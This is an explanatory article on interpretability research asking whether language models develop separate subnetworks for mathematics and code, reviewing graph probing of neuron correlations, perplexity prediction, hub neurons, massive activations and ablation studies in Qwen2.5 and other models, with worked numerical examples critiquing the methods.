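# Do language models develop separate subnetworks for mathematics and code? Evidence from graph probing and neuron ablation

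## Neurons, connectivity and specialisation in a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. The same network continues recipes, court rulings, Python scripts and proofs in number theory, and nobody designs separate parts of it for these jobs. Training might still produce such parts, or it might produce a single mechanism that handles every kind of text. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks, has tools for distinguishing these possibilities, though several of them measure something slightly different from whether a network has separate parts.

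The question about mathematics and code comes from *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026). Their method, graph probing, records which neurons' activations rise and fall together as a model processes a text, and uses that pattern to estimate how well the model predicts the text. In the discussion section of the paper's first version, released in June 2025, they wrote that it was unclear whether specific patterns of connectivity emerge for specific kinds of content, such as mathematical proofs or code. They conjectured that graph probing on more diverse datasets could find neurons with specialised functions. They returned to the question in January 2026 with a test on exam questions from ten subjects.

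### Tokens and perplexity

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. The model families that Zheng and colleagues studied include Alibaba's Qwen. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a vocabulary of 151,643 ordinary tokens and three control tokens. This vocabulary comes from byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges byte sequences that often occur side by side, so that a frequent string becomes one token and a rare one becomes several. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's internal weights so that the token that does come next gets a higher probability.

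Perplexity measures how well this went on a given text. For a text of t tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | all tokens before xᵢ) ),

which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability, and lower is better. Suppose a piece of code continues with the three tokens "return", "total" and ";", and the model had given them probabilities of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. The negative logarithms are 1.386, 2.079 and 0.693. Their average is 1.386, and the exponential of that is 4. On average, then, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

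If the programmer had picked an odd variable name, to which the model gave a probability of only 0.001, that one token would have raised the perplexity from 4 to 20. Code has many closing brackets that are easy to predict and a few names that are very hard to predict, and proofs have a different mixture of easy and hard tokens, so comparing raw perplexity between the two domains reveals little about the model's internals. The useful comparison is between a domain's perplexity before and after a change to the network.

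### Two meanings of "neuron"

Tampering requires parts to tamper with, and here the literature uses one word for two different things.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the smallest Qwen2.5 model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, as having 0.49 billion parameters and 24 layers. Between layers, the model carries a vector of 896 numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and each number is a hidden-state coordinate. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. The block expands the 896 numbers into 4,864, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks the result back to 896 and adds it to the hidden state. The 4,864 units in the middle are the MLP neurons (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, an old name for this kind of block). *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical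 Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists the same sizes for the coding model of that scale, which uses the Qwen2.5 architecture.

Zheng and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a hidden-state coordinate, so their table lists 896 neurons per layer for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Most studies that switch neurons off use the word for MLP neurons. For example, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a neuron as a unit in the intermediate layer of the feed-forward block. It multiplies the number of layers by the units per layer to get each model's total, which is about 2.5 million for Mistral-Large, the largest of its six models. The same calculation gives 116,736 MLP neurons for Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 21,504 hidden-state coordinates.

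The difference is more than one of counting. Each MLP neuron has its own fixed vector of 896 outgoing weights. Writing aⱼ for the activation of neuron j and wⱼ for its outgoing vector, the block adds

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₄₈₆₄w₄₈₆₄

to the hidden state. Switching off one MLP neuron deletes one term of this sum. A hidden-state coordinate, by contrast, is a running total. After layer 12 it contains a share of the token's original embedding (the vector that stands for the token at the input), whatever twelve rounds of attention have added, and contributions from up to 58,368 MLP neurons. Setting it to zero erases all of that at once. A single coordinate also has a weaker claim to a meaning of its own: in principle one could rotate the whole 896-dimensional space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with exactly the same outputs and entirely different coordinates. No such rotation is available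 for MLP neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. So a finding about one sort of neuron doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

In graph probing, "connectivity" means functional connectivity, the correlation between two neurons' activations over the tokens of a text. Two coordinates of a hidden state that both spike at every line break will correlate strongly, even though no weights connect coordinates within a single hidden state. Connectivity can therefore change from one domain to another while the model uses the same neurons. For example, two coordinates might be strongly correlated in code, where line breaks and indentation coincide, and less so in a proof. The conjecture of June 2025 mentions both connectivity patterns and specialised neurons, but evidence for domain-specific patterns is not by itself evidence for domain-specific neurons.

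### Why one neuron may serve several domains

Interpretability researchers have long had reason to expect that some neurons have a clear role and others don't. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes work from 1986 on how a network can spread the representation of a concept over many units. It also describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected recurrent networks (an older design for text) by hand and found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. A neuron that tracks brackets may not be specific to code, because proofs and ordinary prose also contain them.

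A less obvious reason for sharing neurons is that a network may need to represent far more features of text than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. This is the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues class among the core hypotheses of the field, so it is not a settled fact about every model.

The smallest case has two neurons and three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. The strength of a feature is calculated by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the results, and setting a negative total to zero. When only one feature is active, its total is 1 and the other two totals are −0.5, which become zero. Two neurons can therefore store three features without confusion, as long as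 no two are active together.

Switching off the first neuron in this toy network removes the feature at (1, 0), while the other two features still give a reading of 0.75. Someone who tested only that feature and one of the others would conclude that the first neuron is specialised, although it helps represent all three. Switching off the second neuron leaves the feature at (1, 0) unchanged but makes the other two impossible to tell apart.

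Features that rarely occur in the same text can share neurons with almost no interference, and a feature specific to topology proofs is seldom active alongside one specific to database queries. This suggests that superposition favours packing the features of distant domains into the same neurons. A clean division by domain is therefore far from certain, though still possible, since separate neurons avoid interference just as well when the network has room for them. Mathematics and code also require some of the same processing, regardless of superposition, because both introduce names and refer back to them, and both nest one expression inside another.

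Test scores can't show whether a language model has separate subnetworks for mathematics and code. Hui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on pure code and, for comparison, on a mixture of 70% code, 20% ordinary text and 10% mathematics. With the mixture, the model scored 64.5 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 23.8 with pure code. Its two coding scores were slightly lower, at 48.3 compared with 49.8 and 38.3 compared with 40.3. These results are consistent with a network that has separate parts for mathematics and code, and also with one in which the two overlap completely.

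### Probes and ablations

A probe is a simple predictor trained on a network's internal activity. Researchers run many labelled texts through the model, record the activations, train the probe to predict the labels, and test it on texts they held back. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations. Barez and colleagues describe how the technique spread between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could predict a word's syntactic category or a sentence's length from a layer's activations. Some later used the probe's weights to identify individual neurons for a concept. Probing doesn't change the network. It shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether later parts of the network use it.

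In an ablation, researchers fix chosen neurons at some value during a run, or replace their activations, and see what the model can no longer do. The choice of value matters. If a neuron stays around 5 on every text, setting it to zero gives the later layers input they never received in training, and the model may do badly at everything for that reason alone. Setting the neuron to its average of 5 removes only its variation from token to token, which is usually closer to what researchers want to test.

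Any ablation also needs a comparison with the removal of equally many randomly chosen neurons, because removing enough neurons will damage any network. Removing a small random set can do little damage. When Zheng and colleagues set a random 1% of the hidden-state coordinates to zero in the middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models (about nine of the 896 in the smallest), accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell by less than 1%.

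### What "specialised" can mean

Somebody who reports that a model is specialised for code may be making any of three claims:

- Code is decodable: a probe can tell from the model's activity that the text is code.
- Some neurons are selective for code, so that they are more active on it, or matter more to it, than to other text.
- Some set of neurons is necessary for code alone: ablating the set harms code much more than other domains, and harms it beyond what an equally large random set would do.

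Only the claim about necessity describes a domain subnetwork. Decodability is easy to achieve. A program can often recognise code just by counting semicolons and curly braces, so a probe can probably do the same from any layer that still carries some trace of recent tokens.

A hypothetical three-neuron model illustrates how much the claims differ. With all its neurons intact, the model has a perplexity of 8 on proofs and 4 on code.

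| Neuron | Mean activation on proofs | Mean activation on code | Perplexity on proofs without it | Perplexity on code without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24 | 12 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16 | 8 |

A probe can separate code from proofs using neuron A alone. Yet removing A changes nothing, because its outgoing weights are too close to zero to pass the signal to the rest of the network. Neuron B doesn't help the probe, but removing it has the largest effect of the three, tripling perplexity on both domains. Neuron C is more than twice as active on proofs as on code, so a search for "proof neurons" would find it, but removing it doubles perplexity on both domains. This model therefore has no domain subnetwork, even though the domain is decodable and neurons A and C are selective in their activity. A neuron whose removal raised perplexity on code from 4 to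 12 but left it at 8 on proofs would be evidence of such a subnetwork.

Two neurons may perform the same function for code, so that removing either one does no harm but removing both severely impairs the model's performance. Testing neurons one at a time would miss such pairs. The claim about necessity therefore concerns sets of neurons, and a harmless ablation of a single neuron is only weak evidence that the neuron is not involved in code.

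In real networks, information can be decodable from the activations without being necessary for the network's output. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a puzzle-solving network (not a language model) on Sudoku, mazes and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Linear probes recovered many task variables from its activations, but ablating the directions the probes found had weak effects, or about the same effect as ablating random directions.

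*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to analyse a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in a language model. The autoencoder is an auxiliary network that represents activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The features that best matched the probe's weights generally did not drive the model's behaviour. Features chosen for both their match to the probe and how active they were changed that behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as those chosen for their match alone. This is a problem for attempts to find code neurons by looking for the largest weights in a probe.

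A model can also rely on activations that a probe reads poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer, an image model with an architecture similar to a language model's, fine-tuned to count objects. They copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another, a technique called activation patching. In the final layers, probes read the count from the image patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, yet copying the activations could change the model's answer from one object to two. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images. A layer where a probe fails to recognise code may therefore still contain neurons that the model needs to write it.

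## Graph probing and the connectivity shared by all text

### From hidden states to a graph

Zheng and colleagues run a language model as usual on a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens and record the hidden state that one layer produces at each token. For Qwen2.5-0.5B and a text of 512 tokens, this gives a table with 896 rows, one per hidden-state coordinate, and 512 columns, one per token. They then borrow a method from neuroscience, where researchers correlate the activity of brain regions during a scan and treat the correlations as a network.

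Write hᵢ(k) for the value of coordinate i at token k, and h̄ᵢ for its average over the text. The edge between coordinates i and j is their Pearson correlation:

aᵢⱼ = Σₖ (hᵢ(k) − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ(k) − h̄ⱼ) / √( Σₖ (hᵢ(k) − h̄ᵢ)² · Σₖ (hⱼ(k) − h̄ⱼ)² )

The result lies between −1 and 1. Here is one edge for an invented text of four tokens, in which both coordinates have an average of 3:

| Token | Coordinate i | Coordinate j | Deviation of i | Deviation of j | Product |
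|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| total | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ; | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| line break | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The products add up to 13, and the squared deviations add up to 14 for each coordinate, so the edge is 13/√(14 · 14) = 13/14, or about 0.93. Without the line break, both averages would be 2 and the correlation would be only 0.5. A single token on which two coordinates jump together can turn a moderate edge into a very strong one.

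The formula subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its spread, so a coordinate with very small values can have edges as strong as one with very large values. Shuffling the columns after the run would not change the graph, even though Zheng and colleagues describe the rows as time series.

Repeating the calculation for every pair of neurons in Qwen2.5-0.5B fills a matrix of 896 × 896 = 802,816 entries. The matrix is symmetric and has ones on its diagonal, which leaves 400,960 distinct edges. The resulting graph is the neural topology of one text at one layer.

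In the January 2026 revision, the probe's input is the matrix flattened into a list. A linear probe estimates the text's perplexity from a weighted sum of the entries, while a small multi-layer perceptron estimates it using 32 intermediate units and a nonlinearity. For each model, Zheng and colleagues collected about 10,000 texts, discarded the 1% with the highest and the 1% with the lowest perplexity, and rescaled the remaining perplexities to run from 0 to 1. They trained the probe on 80% of the texts and tested it on the other 20%.

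In the June 2025 version, Zheng and colleagues used a graph neural network instead. Each coordinate starts with a learned vector of 32 numbers. The network replaces this vector with a sum of all the coordinates' vectors, each weighted by its edge to the coordinate being updated. It then applies a learned matrix and sets negative values to zero. The average and maximum over all coordinates give 64 numbers, from which a small perceptron computes the perplexity. The January revision keeps this design in an appendix as a way to save parameters. It also adds a comparison with probes on activations, a search for hub neurons and the test on exam subjects.

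### How well the graph predicts perplexity

R² compares a probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average perplexity. A probe that does no better than that guess scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 1. The June version gives these results on held-out texts for three families of open models: OpenAI's GPT-2, Pythia (a family built for research on training) and Qwen2.5.

| Model | Coordinates per layer | Edges kept | R² |
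|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | all | 0.85 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | all | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | all | 0.89 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 10% | 0.90 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 10% | 0.92 |
| Pythia-12B | 5,120 | 1% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 10% | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 10% | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5,120 | 5% | 0.82 |

For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the mean squared error was 0.0036, so a typical prediction missed by about 6% of the dataset's perplexity range. Without the nonlinearity, the probe still reached 0.80 on GPT-2, 0.89 on Pythia-160M and 0.86 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, so a weighted sum can capture most of the relationship.

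For the larger models, Zheng and colleagues dropped the weak edges because the full graphs took too much computation to process. They first tested how much accuracy this loses on the three small models. With only the strongest 10% of edges, R² fell to 0.77–0.78 on all three. A wider probe, with 256 numbers per coordinate instead of 32, raised it to 0.84–0.87, so part of the loss came from the small probe. With 1% of edges, which is about 4,000 pairs for Qwen2.5-0.5B, predicted and actual perplexity still had a correlation above 0.71. Squaring 0.71 gives 0.50, so a probe at the bottom of that range accounts for at most half of the variation between texts, which is a lot for so few edges but well below what the full graph provides.

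All 12 layers of GPT-2 and of Pythia-160M gave usable predictions, though the middle layers did best, with correlations above 0.91 in GPT-2 and above 0.93 in Pythia-160M. Zheng and colleagues examined only a middle layer in the larger models.

The June results for Pythia are harder to interpret because Zheng and colleagues used the Pile, which mixes web pages with code, scientific papers and other sources. Typical perplexity differs between these kinds of text, so a probe that only recognised code would predict perplexity better than chance. They used OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, for the other two families. The January revision reduces the problem by using OpenWebText for every family, although web pages also vary in kind.

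### What the probe may be picking up

If perplexity can be predicted from the graph, this could be because the model's performance depends on how its neurons are connected, or because the graph reflects properties of the text that make it easy or hard to predict.

The January revision compares probes on topology with probes on activations. For perplexity, the baseline is a probe on each coordinate's average activation. A separate test pairs the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit common misconceptions, with true and false answers. Probes on topology classified the 5,918 resulting texts up to 9.73% more accurately than probes on activations. Zheng and colleagues take such results as evidence that topology is more informative than activations.

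However, the graph gives a probe more information than averaged activations do. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the graph provides 400,960 numbers per text, while the averages provide 896. Averaging also discards how activations vary from token to token. For example, if two coordinates both alternate between 1 and −1, their averages are 0 whether they rise and fall together or in opposition, but their correlation is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The graph probe could perform better just because the graph is a much fuller summary of the same activations.

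The graph neural network result partly addresses this objection. With 32-number vectors, the network has about 32,000 learned weights for Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 802,816 for a linear probe on the flattened matrix, and it still reached an R² of 0.89. The result therefore doesn't depend on giving every edge its own weight, but all 400,960 edges still enter the calculation. A fairer baseline would be another summary of the activations with about as many values as there are edges, such as the activations at several hundred separate tokens.

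Text length may also link the graph to perplexity. Longer texts tend to have lower perplexity because later tokens have more context before them, which usually makes them easier to predict. Length also affects the edges, because two unrelated coordinates will show a chance correlation of roughly 1/√t over t independent tokens, which is about 0.06 at 256 tokens and 0.03 at 1,024. Length can't be the whole explanation, since Zheng and colleagues found no clear relationship in GPT-2 between perplexity and the total strength of all edges. But a trained probe can still combine a weak signal like this with others.

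A result in the June version makes the influence of the text harder to dismiss. Graphs from models trained for only eight steps already predicted perplexity. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as the early emergence of meaningful topology. But these models had learned hardly anything about language. Their perplexity was still in the tens of thousands, and guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 50,000.

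One thing a model can learn very quickly is that some tokens are more common than others. Suppose it has learned only that, and gives token x the probability q(x) regardless of context. If f(x) is the share of a text's tokens that are x, then

log PPL = −Σₓ f(x) log q(x).

Perplexity then depends only on which tokens the text contains and how often. The graph depends on the same shares. If each token x always produced the same vector, with values eₓ(i) and eₓ(j) on coordinates i and j, the covariance from which their edge is computed would be

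Σₓ f(x) eₓ(i) eₓ(j) − h̄ᵢ h̄ⱼ.

This would hold even if the vectors were random. A probe could therefore learn to predict perplexity at step eight from the text's vocabulary, even if the network had no learned organisation. This is an inference from how early training works, and real layers also mix in context. Training a probe on token counts and text length alone would help test it by showing how much the graph adds. A comparison with a completely untrained model would be less informative, because its perplexity hardly varies with the text and a probe has little to predict.

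*Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models* (He, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) includes a control of this kind for a different task. It applies graph probing to models that take both images and text, to detect hallucinations, which are answers the image doesn't support. Graph probes classified 79% to 91% of answers correctly, depending on the model, compared with 65% to 66% for a probe on averaged word embeddings and 50% to 64% for one on length. The text alone therefore accounted for some of the performance, but not all of it. Perplexity is more closely tied to vocabulary than hallucination is, so the share explained by text could be quite different for perplexity.

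### Matching graphs across models

If different models organised their neurons similarly, that would be evidence for a common structure behind next-token prediction. To test this, Zheng and colleagues fed the same texts to two models and trained a graph neural network on each model's graphs. They trained the two networks together to give similar summaries to graphs from the same text and dissimilar summaries to graphs from different texts. They then measured how reliably the matching pair ranked above non-matching pairs on new texts. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

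GPT-2 matched with itself scored 98.64. Pairs from different generations of Qwen scored between 93.27 and 96.10. Across families, GPT-2 and Pythia scored 92.00, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 scored 91.11, and Pythia and Qwen2.5 scored 87.39. Zheng and colleagues also continued training Pythia-160M for up to 16,000 steps from a late checkpoint. The graphs still scored above 96, although the model's weights had changed by 8.74%.

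A high matching score shows that two models' graphs contain some of the same information about a text, but not that the same kinds of neurons are connected in both models. Even if the two graphs encoded a text's topic in completely different sets of edges, the trained networks could still match them, because each network learns its own mapping into the common summary. The June version presents the matching as a sign that different models converge on similar topologies, which is a stronger conclusion than the test supports. Related models do score higher than unrelated ones, which suggests that graphs from the same family are easier to align, as one would expect from models with similar designs and training data.

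### Hub neurons and the default network

The January revision also examines what the graphs of different texts have in common. A neuron's degree is the sum of the absolute values of its edges, and the neurons with the highest degree are the hubs. Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs of the whole OpenWebText dataset for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, picked the top 50 hubs, and counted how often each was also a hub in the graph of an individual text. Nearly 40 of the 50 were hubs in every text.

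Chance is very unlikely to explain this overlap. If each text picked 50 of the 896 coordinates at random, the probability of a given coordinate being picked for ten texts in a row would be less than one in a trillion. Zheng and colleagues call the stable part a default network, by analogy with the brain, and suggest that it is a fundamental organising principle of these models.

He and colleagues found similar stability in vision–language models. They compared hubs chosen by degree in the full graph with neurons chosen for high activation, and with hubs computed from only the text tokens or only the image tokens. The full-graph hubs recurred most often across inputs, and the most stable were in the middle layers.

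A hub that is present in every text is unlikely to be specific to mathematics or code. If domain-specific neurons exist, they must appear as deviations from this common pattern. But the stability of the hubs doesn't show what they do, or even whether the model uses them.

### What happens without the hubs

To test whether the models use the hubs, Zheng and colleagues set the 1% of coordinates with the highest degree to zero at every token in the middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy on MMLU dropped by 45.4% in the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 57.5% at 1.5 billion, 61.6% at 3 billion, 66.6% at 7 billion and 69.8% at 14 billion. Zeroing the same number of coordinates chosen by activation reduced accuracy less, but still by at least 20%. Zeroing random coordinates reduced it by less than 1%.

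These percentages are probably shares of the original accuracy rather than percentage points, judging by a separate experiment in the same paper. When Zheng and colleagues removed the 25% of coordinates with the lowest degree from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy dropped by 11.73% and remained just over 51%. The original accuracy was therefore about 58% if the drop was relative, or about 63% if it was in percentage points. From either starting point, a drop of 57.5 percentage points would leave accuracy between 0 and 6%, while a relative drop of 57.5% would leave it at 25% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions.

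The other models fit this reading too. If each ended at exactly 25%, relative drops of the reported sizes would put their original accuracies at about 46%, 59%, 65%, 75% and 83%, a believable progression from the smallest model to the largest. So the drops are almost certainly relative, and removing the hubs brings all five models down to about chance. The larger percentage drops in larger models then don't mean that those models depend more on their hubs, because a model that starts with higher accuracy has further to fall before it reaches 25%.

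When a model guesses on every subject, the experiment can't distinguish a loss of knowledge from a general breakdown. In the June version, zeroing GPT-2's highest-degree neurons multiplied its perplexity by up to 263, far more than zeroing its lowest-degree neurons did. This is some evidence that, at least in GPT-2, these hubs matter for predicting text and not just for answering in the right format.

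This distinction between prediction and test scores matters because one can change without a matching change in the other. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that are highly active on four prompts covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They use "neuron" in yet another sense, for a single row or column of any of the model's weight matrices, including those in the attention step. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, they found 90 such neurons, 0.0072% of the total. Setting them to zero reduced MMLU accuracy from 71.3% to 0, reduced mathematics and code scores to 0, and raised perplexity on web text from 11.78 to 522.

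In Qwen3-8B, however, scores on all four benchmarks fell to 0 while perplexity rose only from 15.74 to 19.53. Removing the same number of random neurons raised it to 17.15. A model can fail every question on a test and still predict ordinary text almost as well as before, so MMLU results alone wouldn't have shown whether the hubs of Qwen2.5 contribute to next-token prediction.

The joint collapse of mathematics and code in these experiments is weaker evidence for shared machinery than it seems, because Ji and colleagues selected neurons that were active on all four prompts and would have missed any that were important for only one. They do show that removing a very small set of neurons can disable both domains. When an ablation damages code, the damage could therefore come from a few such neurons among the many removed, even if the researchers chose the set for its activity on code.

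### Massive activations on the first token

A less interesting explanation for the hubs is massive activations, hidden-state values that can exceed the usual ones by several orders of magnitude. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied them in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. These activations occur on a few tokens, most consistently the first token of the text, and in only a few coordinates, which spike together in almost fixed proportions.

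In Qwen2.5-7B, the feed-forward blocks of the fourth and fifth of 28 layers add these values to the hidden state, and the last two layers cancel them. The values remain in the layers in between, including the fourteenth, which Zheng and colleagues used for this model. The formula in the June version sums over all tokens, including the first, and neither version mentions excluding the first token.

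One such token has a large effect on a correlation. Take two coordinates that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 over 512 tokens, except that both have a value of 50 at the first token. The spike adds

50² · 511/512² ≈ 4.87

to the variance of each coordinate and the same amount to their covariance. Their correlation is therefore about 4.87/(1 + 4.87) = 0.83, although they have nothing else in common. With 256 tokens it would be 0.91, and with 1,024 tokens 0.71. An edge of this kind exists in every text and its strength depends on the text's length, so it could contribute both to the default network and to the prediction of perplexity.

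The explanation has a gap, because a hub needs strong edges to many neurons and massive activations occur in only a few. Four edges of 0.83 add just 3.3 to a neuron's degree, which is little in a sum over 895 edges. Smaller deviations in the other coordinates could account for the rest. If every ordinary coordinate has a value of 5 at the first token, five times its usual spread, its correlation with a coordinate that spikes to 50 is about 0.20, while two ordinary coordinates have a correlation of only about 0.05. The spiking coordinate would then have roughly four times the degree of the rest and would be a hub in every text. To produce nearly 40 stable hubs, the first token would need to stand out strongly in dozens of coordinates and to a lesser extent in most others. This would have to be measured in Qwen2.5. Sun and colleagues don't examine correlation graphs, so the link between massive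 activations and hubs is a plausible inference.

The first token could determine the hubs even though ranking by activation picks out different neurons, because correlation ignores scale. A coordinate that spikes to 5 against a background of 0.1 has the same edges as one that spikes to 50 against a background of 1, but a ranking by activation would put the two far apart. This could account for two findings that seem to count against the first-token explanation. He and colleagues found that hubs chosen by degree recur more often than neurons chosen by activation, and in the MMLU experiment the hubs mattered more than the most active neurons. Both findings suggest that hubs are not simply the coordinates with the largest values, but the first token could still determine which coordinates are hubs.

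Another objection comes from the ablations of Ji and colleagues. If the neurons they ablated carried only a large constant, replacing each one's activation with a typical value should not have lowered benchmark scores. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they replaced each activation with either its average over a response or its value at the first generated token, and both replacements brought all four benchmark scores to 0. Those neurons evidently carry information that changes from token to token. However, hidden-state coordinates are a different kind of unit, and neither replacement value comes from the first token of the prompt, where a massive activation would usually be.

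Whether the hubs come from massive activations affects how to interpret the MMLU experiment. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations make the hidden state of the affected tokens nearly constant, so it acts as extra parameters for later layers. Setting these values to zero may well break a model trained with them. But models can predict text just as well without massive activations if they are trained with a different form of normalisation, the step that rescales the hidden state before each block. If the hubs came from massive activations, the default network would be a by-product of a design choice that many current models share, and would be little evidence of how a model divides its work between kinds of text.

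Recomputing the graphs without the first token would show whether the same 40 or so neurons remain hubs. If they do, their edges reflect how activity varies through the whole text. A further test would set the hubs to zero at the first token only and, in a separate run, at all later tokens only. If zeroing them at the first token alone brought MMLU accuracy down to chance, the damage would come from losing a nearly constant value at the start of the text.

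## Predicting a question's subject from neuron connectivity

A default network that stays the same for every text can coexist with smaller patterns that depend on the domain. In an appendix to the January 2026 revision, Zheng and colleagues looked for such patterns using exam questions and the smallest Qwen2.5 model. They trained a probe to identify a question's subject from its graph, compared the subjects' average graphs, and searched for a single neuron that matters more to some subjects than to others.

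### The ten subjects

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten answer options per question instead of four. Zheng and colleagues kept the ten subjects with the most questions and turned each question into a graph of the 896 hidden-state coordinates. They trained a linear probe on the flattened graphs, as they did for perplexity, but with one weighted sum for each subject. The probe predicts the subject with the highest sum.

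Computer science was almost certainly not one of the ten subjects. MMLU-Pro's public test set has 12,032 questions in 14 categories, from mathematics with 1,351 down to history with 381. The tenth-largest category, business, has 789 questions, while computer science ranks thirteenth with 410. If the catch-all category "other" were left out, biology would take tenth place, not computer science.

The test also included no source code or proofs. The mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro are multiple choice, so they are a different kind of text from proofs. The experiment therefore addresses the idea that a text's subject affects which neurons rise and fall together, which is broader than the conjecture of June 2025. It can't show whether mathematics and code have different patterns, because it included no code.

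### How well the probe did

The probe on graphs was more accurate than a probe on activations on nearly every subject. Its advantage was 9.39% on average and just over 28.16% on the subject where the gap was largest. Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models develop distinct, linearly separable connectivity patterns for different domains of knowledge.

"Linearly separable" means that weighted sums of the edges are enough to tell the subjects apart. This is easy to achieve on the questions used for training, because each graph has 400,960 distinct edges and the ten largest categories contain only about 10,000 questions. With so many edges per question, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, including random ones. Accuracy is therefore evidence that the edges differ by subject only when it is measured on questions the probe has not seen.

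The gain over activations doesn't reveal much about domains either. As with perplexity, the graph summarizes the same activations much more fully than their averages do, so a probe on it has more information to use. Subject is also visible without a graph. When the prompt contains a few solved examples, the activations in a model's early layers cluster by subject, with related subjects close together.

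A probe on token counts alone would again be a more informative comparison. Someone who had never studied physics could sort most physics questions from law questions by looking for "velocity" and "plaintiff". If token counts identified the subject as accurately as the graph did, the graph's accuracy would show only that the activations still contain some information about the words.

### How vocabulary and length can shape the graph

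Suppose an equals sign raises two coordinates by 3 each, in every subject, and that the coordinates otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If equals signs make up a share f of the tokens, the correlation between the two coordinates is

9f(1 − f) / (1 + 9f(1 − f)).

This gives 0.45 for a physics question where one token in ten is an equals sign, and 0.02 for a law question where one token in 500 is. A probe could easily use this edge to separate physics from law, but the edge differs only because equals signs are more frequent in the physics question. The model responds to an equals sign in exactly the same way in both subjects, and neither coordinate is reserved for physics.

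Real edges combine thousands of such effects, and some may well come from processing that only physics questions require. We can't distinguish those effects from the effects of vocabulary using the probe's accuracy.

A probe may also infer a question's subject from its length. Law questions often describe a dispute before asking about it, while a mathematics question can be a single line. If massive activations on the first token contribute to the graph, the edges they create are weaker in longer texts. This would help a probe recognise long questions, and therefore law questions, without any information about legal content.

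### Average graphs of the subjects

Zheng and colleagues also averaged the graphs of all questions in each subject and correlated the averages for each of the 45 pairs of subjects. For mathematics and law, for example, they paired each edge of the average mathematics graph with the matching edge of the average law graph and calculated the correlation across these pairs of edges.

All 45 correlations were above 0.9. Mathematics, physics and engineering correlated above 0.98 with one another and below 0.95 with law. The sciences and engineering formed one cluster and the social sciences another. Zheng and colleagues take the high correlations as further evidence of a default network, and the differences between them as evidence of patterns specific to each subject.

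A simple model roughly estimates the size of these differences. Suppose each subject's average graph is the sum of a pattern shared by all subjects and its own deviation, and that the deviations are unrelated and equally large. If the variance of each deviation across the edges is v times that of the shared pattern, the correlation between two subjects is 1/(1 + v). A correlation of 0.98 gives v = 0.020, 0.95 gives v = 0.053, and 0.9 gives v = 0.11. By this estimate, the deviations have less than about a ninth of the shared pattern's variance for any pair of subjects, and about a fiftieth or less for mathematics, physics and engineering. The shared pattern could include effects of little interest, such as those of the first token or of a question format that every subject uses.

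A probe can identify a question's subject even though the subjects' average graphs are nearly the same, because it can combine small differences across many edges. For example, an edge might be 0.02 stronger on average in physics than in law, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions. That edge alone would be almost useless for telling the two subjects apart. But if 400 edges differed like this and varied independently, adding them up would classify about 98% of questions correctly. The edges of a real graph are far from independent, so a probe would need more of them, but it has 400,960 available.

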